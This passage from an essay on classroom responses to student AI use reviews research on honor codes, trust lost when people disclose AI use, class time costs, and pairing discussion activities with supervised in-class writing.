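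The note helped because criticism is ambiguous. A student who gets an essay back covered in corrections may wonder whether the teacher wants to help or thinks little of them, and students who expect bias have more reason to wonder. The note gave them reason to believe the teacher wanted to help. A question about AI can be just as ambiguous, since "How did you write this?" may express interest or an accusation. A teacher could use the same method by saying, "I ask everyone to explain their argument because I expect a lot from this class, and I think you can do it."

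Earlier laboratory studies that Yeager and colleagues describe suggest that wording matters. General praise followed by criticism didn't help African American college students more than criticism alone. Neither high standards nor assurance worked alone, and students needed both. A friendly conversation about values might therefore do little for trust if the teacher's next question about an essay sounds like an accusation.

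These experiments are a limited guide to the plays. The notes were private and came with detailed comments on a student's own work, while a play is a discussion for the whole class. The effects were generally strongest for African American students, whose mistrust had a specific cause. No one appears to have directly replicated the essay experiments either, which is a serious gap given how small the first one was.

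### Honor codes

Under an honor code, students promise not to cheat. Some American colleges with traditional codes hold exams without a supervisor and let students help judge accusations. Align on the Line is similar because students take some responsibility for the rules.

Donald McCabe and Linda Treviño published the best-known survey on the subject in 1993. It covered more than 6,000 students at 31 American colleges, some with honor codes and some without. Students at colleges with codes reported less cheating. But students' own cheating was most strongly associated with how much they thought their peers cheated.

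This was not an experiment. Honest students may prefer colleges with codes, and a college with little cheating may find it easier to keep one. Students who have signed a pledge may also be less willing to admit breaking it. Even if codes reduce cheating, they usually come with penalties and years of tradition, which a 45-minute discussion in a tenth-grade class doesn't have.

The finding about peers may be more useful to schools. In the Dartmouth survey, far more college students thought their peers looked up answers with AI than said they did so themselves. If students answer honestly, an anonymous poll about their own behavior could correct an exaggerated belief about their peers. Scout the Field collects reasons for hiding AI use but doesn't measure how many students hide it, so a wall covered with reasons could leave an honest student thinking everyone else cheats.

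### Whether admitting AI use builds trust

*The Transparency Dilemma*, a 2025 paper by Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona, found that people who disclosed that they had used AI were trusted less. This happened in all 13 of the paper's experiments, which had more than 5,000 participants in total. The finding contradicts the common assumption that being open about AI use increases trust. EDUCAUSE Review's *From Prompt to Practice*, for example, describes transparency about AI use as "a safeguard for trust."

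Students' trust in a professor fell by 16% when they learned that the professor had used AI for grading, according to *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025). Glessmer (2025), a university teacher, explains in a blog post about the study that students trusted this professor less than one who said nothing or one who had used a human teaching assistant. The comparison with the assistant suggests that students weren't only objecting to the professor handing off the grading.

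Trust still fell when people softened the disclosure by saying that they had used AI only for proofreading or that a human had checked its work. Schilke and Reimann write in EGADE Business School's *I Use AI at Work — Should I Disclose It?* that it also fell whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. People with a positive view of technology reacted less strongly, but familiarity with AI made no clear difference. Schilke and Reimann think people expect human effort in certain kinds of work, so admitting AI use makes the work seem less legitimate.

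Schilke told Ober that trust falls further when someone else reveals the AI use, whether with a detector or in some other way, than when the user discloses it. Ella Stapleton and Marie, the two college students, made a similar discovery when they found traces of ChatGPT in their professors' material. In the University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (2025), Schilke and Reimann conclude that being upfront may be the better policy after all.

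Whether it is better depends partly on the chance of being found out. Let *d* be the trust lost by disclosing, *e* the larger loss from exposure, and *q* the chance of exposure. Someone who cares only about keeping trust should disclose when

q × e > d

Suppose disclosure reduces trust by 16%, as it did for the professor, and exposure would reduce it by 24%, an invented figure. Disclosure is then better when the chance of exposure is above two-thirds. If exposure would reduce trust by 40%, that threshold falls to 40%. A teacher may also think that students have a right to know who or what graded their work, even if telling them reduces their trust.

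Students who disclose AI use may face similar consequences. Matthew Vetter and colleagues studied undergraduates at several institutions in 2025 and found that those who disclosed AI use were more likely to face accusations than those who hid it, according to a summary by the University of Economics – Varna. Disclosure may not have caused all of the accusations, since students who use AI heavily may be more likely both to disclose it and to attract suspicion. Still, in the history class, a student who obeys the rule and hands in a chatbot's comments could make the teacher suspicious of the whole essay, while one who hides them may seem not to have used AI.

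This evidence is a bigger problem for some plays than for others. Students don't have to disclose their own behavior in Align on the Line, where they can discuss possible uses of AI, or in Scout the Field, where they can answer anonymously. In Watch the Replay, they choose a real experience of their own or a story they have heard, and share part of it with classmates. One version puts the maps on the wall. The Center advises teachers to acknowledge clear missteps honestly, but its guide doesn't cover whether a student who reveals one can be punished. Teachers would need to settle that before the activity begins.

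Align on the Line might also reduce the loss of trust when people disclose AI use. Schilke and Reimann suggest that disclosure would probably damage trust less where a group sees AI use as normal and legitimate, though they don't claim to have shown this. A class that has agreed to allow AI feedback on drafts has made that use legitimate, at least for one essay. Glessmer also asks whether the AI use deserves to be seen as legitimate. A class might discuss AI grading openly and reasonably decide against it.

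Some results from outside education are less discouraging. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust*, a study of how readers respond to AI in news writing, found that not every disclosure of AI use lowered trust. About two-thirds of participants preferred detailed disclosures, and most of those who preferred a single line wanted the option of more detail if they needed it. A student may likewise react differently to a teacher who explains exactly how AI helped with grading than to one who only says that it did.

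### Time, proof of learning and cheating that pays

The conversations take class time. If every play took 45 minutes, a teacher who used Align on the Line before each of six essays and the other four plays once would spend 450 minutes on them, or nine 50-minute lessons in a 180-lesson year (5%). A teacher could use fewer plays, and several teachers could share the work so that students didn't sort their values in every subject. Teachers also already spend time investigating suspicious essays, so a session that prevented a few disputes might save as much time as it took, though nobody has measured whether it does.

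Yvette Renteria, a former principal who now works at Common Sense Media, told Fowler that many teachers just want to teach their subject and don't know what they are supposed to know about AI. She suggests that teachers learn alongside their students, for example by having everyone ask a chatbot the same question and then working out which answers are correct.

A more basic objection is that a conversation about AI doesn't show what a student has learned. The school psychologist in Fortune argues that schools should ask whether there is evidence of learning, as well as whether students are cheating. After a successful round of Find Your Feet, the history teacher might know that a student values independence and worries about disappointing their parents, but not whether the student could explain why submarine warfare mattered in 1917. Tench and colleagues hope that talking will let teachers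 see their students again, but teachers would have to talk with students about history to find out whether they had learned it.

A student who gains by cheating may also take part sincerely, agree to the rule and then break it. In the earlier example of weak detection, a generated essay gained a student 10 points and the expected loss from a penalty was only 6. Suppose a student also feels bad about breaking a rule the class made together, and let *s* be the size of that feeling in points. The student does better by being honest when

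6 + s > 10

or when *s* is more than 4. A good conversation might achieve that for many students, especially those who never wanted to cheat. It would do nothing to stop a student for whom *s* is zero. If that student's grade then beat everyone else's, the pressure on honest students to cheat would return.

Tench and colleagues can fairly reply that bans and detectors don't stop every determined cheat either. Renteria argues that no policy, rule or ban matters without conversations across the whole school community, and Fowler adds that a ban leaves the pressure on students in place and gives them something else to hide. But teachers may also need the authority to act when a conversation fails, and better conversations wouldn't give them that authority. A high school math teacher in the Center for Digital Thriving's *Agency-Centered AI Literacy* said of one case, "I considered it cheating,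 but my hands were tied in terms of penalizing."

### Combining conversation with supervised work

Conversation and supervised assessment could make up for some of each other's weaknesses. Casey Cuny, the California teacher who now has students do most of their writing in class, told Fortune (2025) that teachers also have to ask what cheating is, because "the lines are getting blurred."

The history class could use Align on the Line to set the rules for research and drafting, then do the graded writing in a supervised lesson with only the sources and a page of handwritten notes. A student who let a chatbot choose the argument at home would still have to understand it well enough to defend it on paper. As in the University of Sydney's two-lane approach, the home draft would count as practice, so the teacher could give advice on it without first deciding whether the student wrote it. Students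 would also have less reason to fear that good writing would be mistaken for AI's, since the teacher would see them write.

Supervision could undermine the conversation if students took it as proof that the teacher didn't trust them. It would seem less like an accusation if the teacher supervised everyone and announced this before the writing started. As Yeager and colleagues' experiments suggest, the teacher could explain it as a chance for students to meet a high standard that the teacher believes they can reach. Students could also help decide how much of the essay to write in class and what notes to bring.

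Using both approaches would take up 21 of 180 lessons, or about 12% of the year, with nine lessons for playing Align on the Line and 12 for supervised essays. A teacher could save time by using the game and supervision for only the two or three largest assignments. Smaller homework could then count for little or nothing toward the grade.
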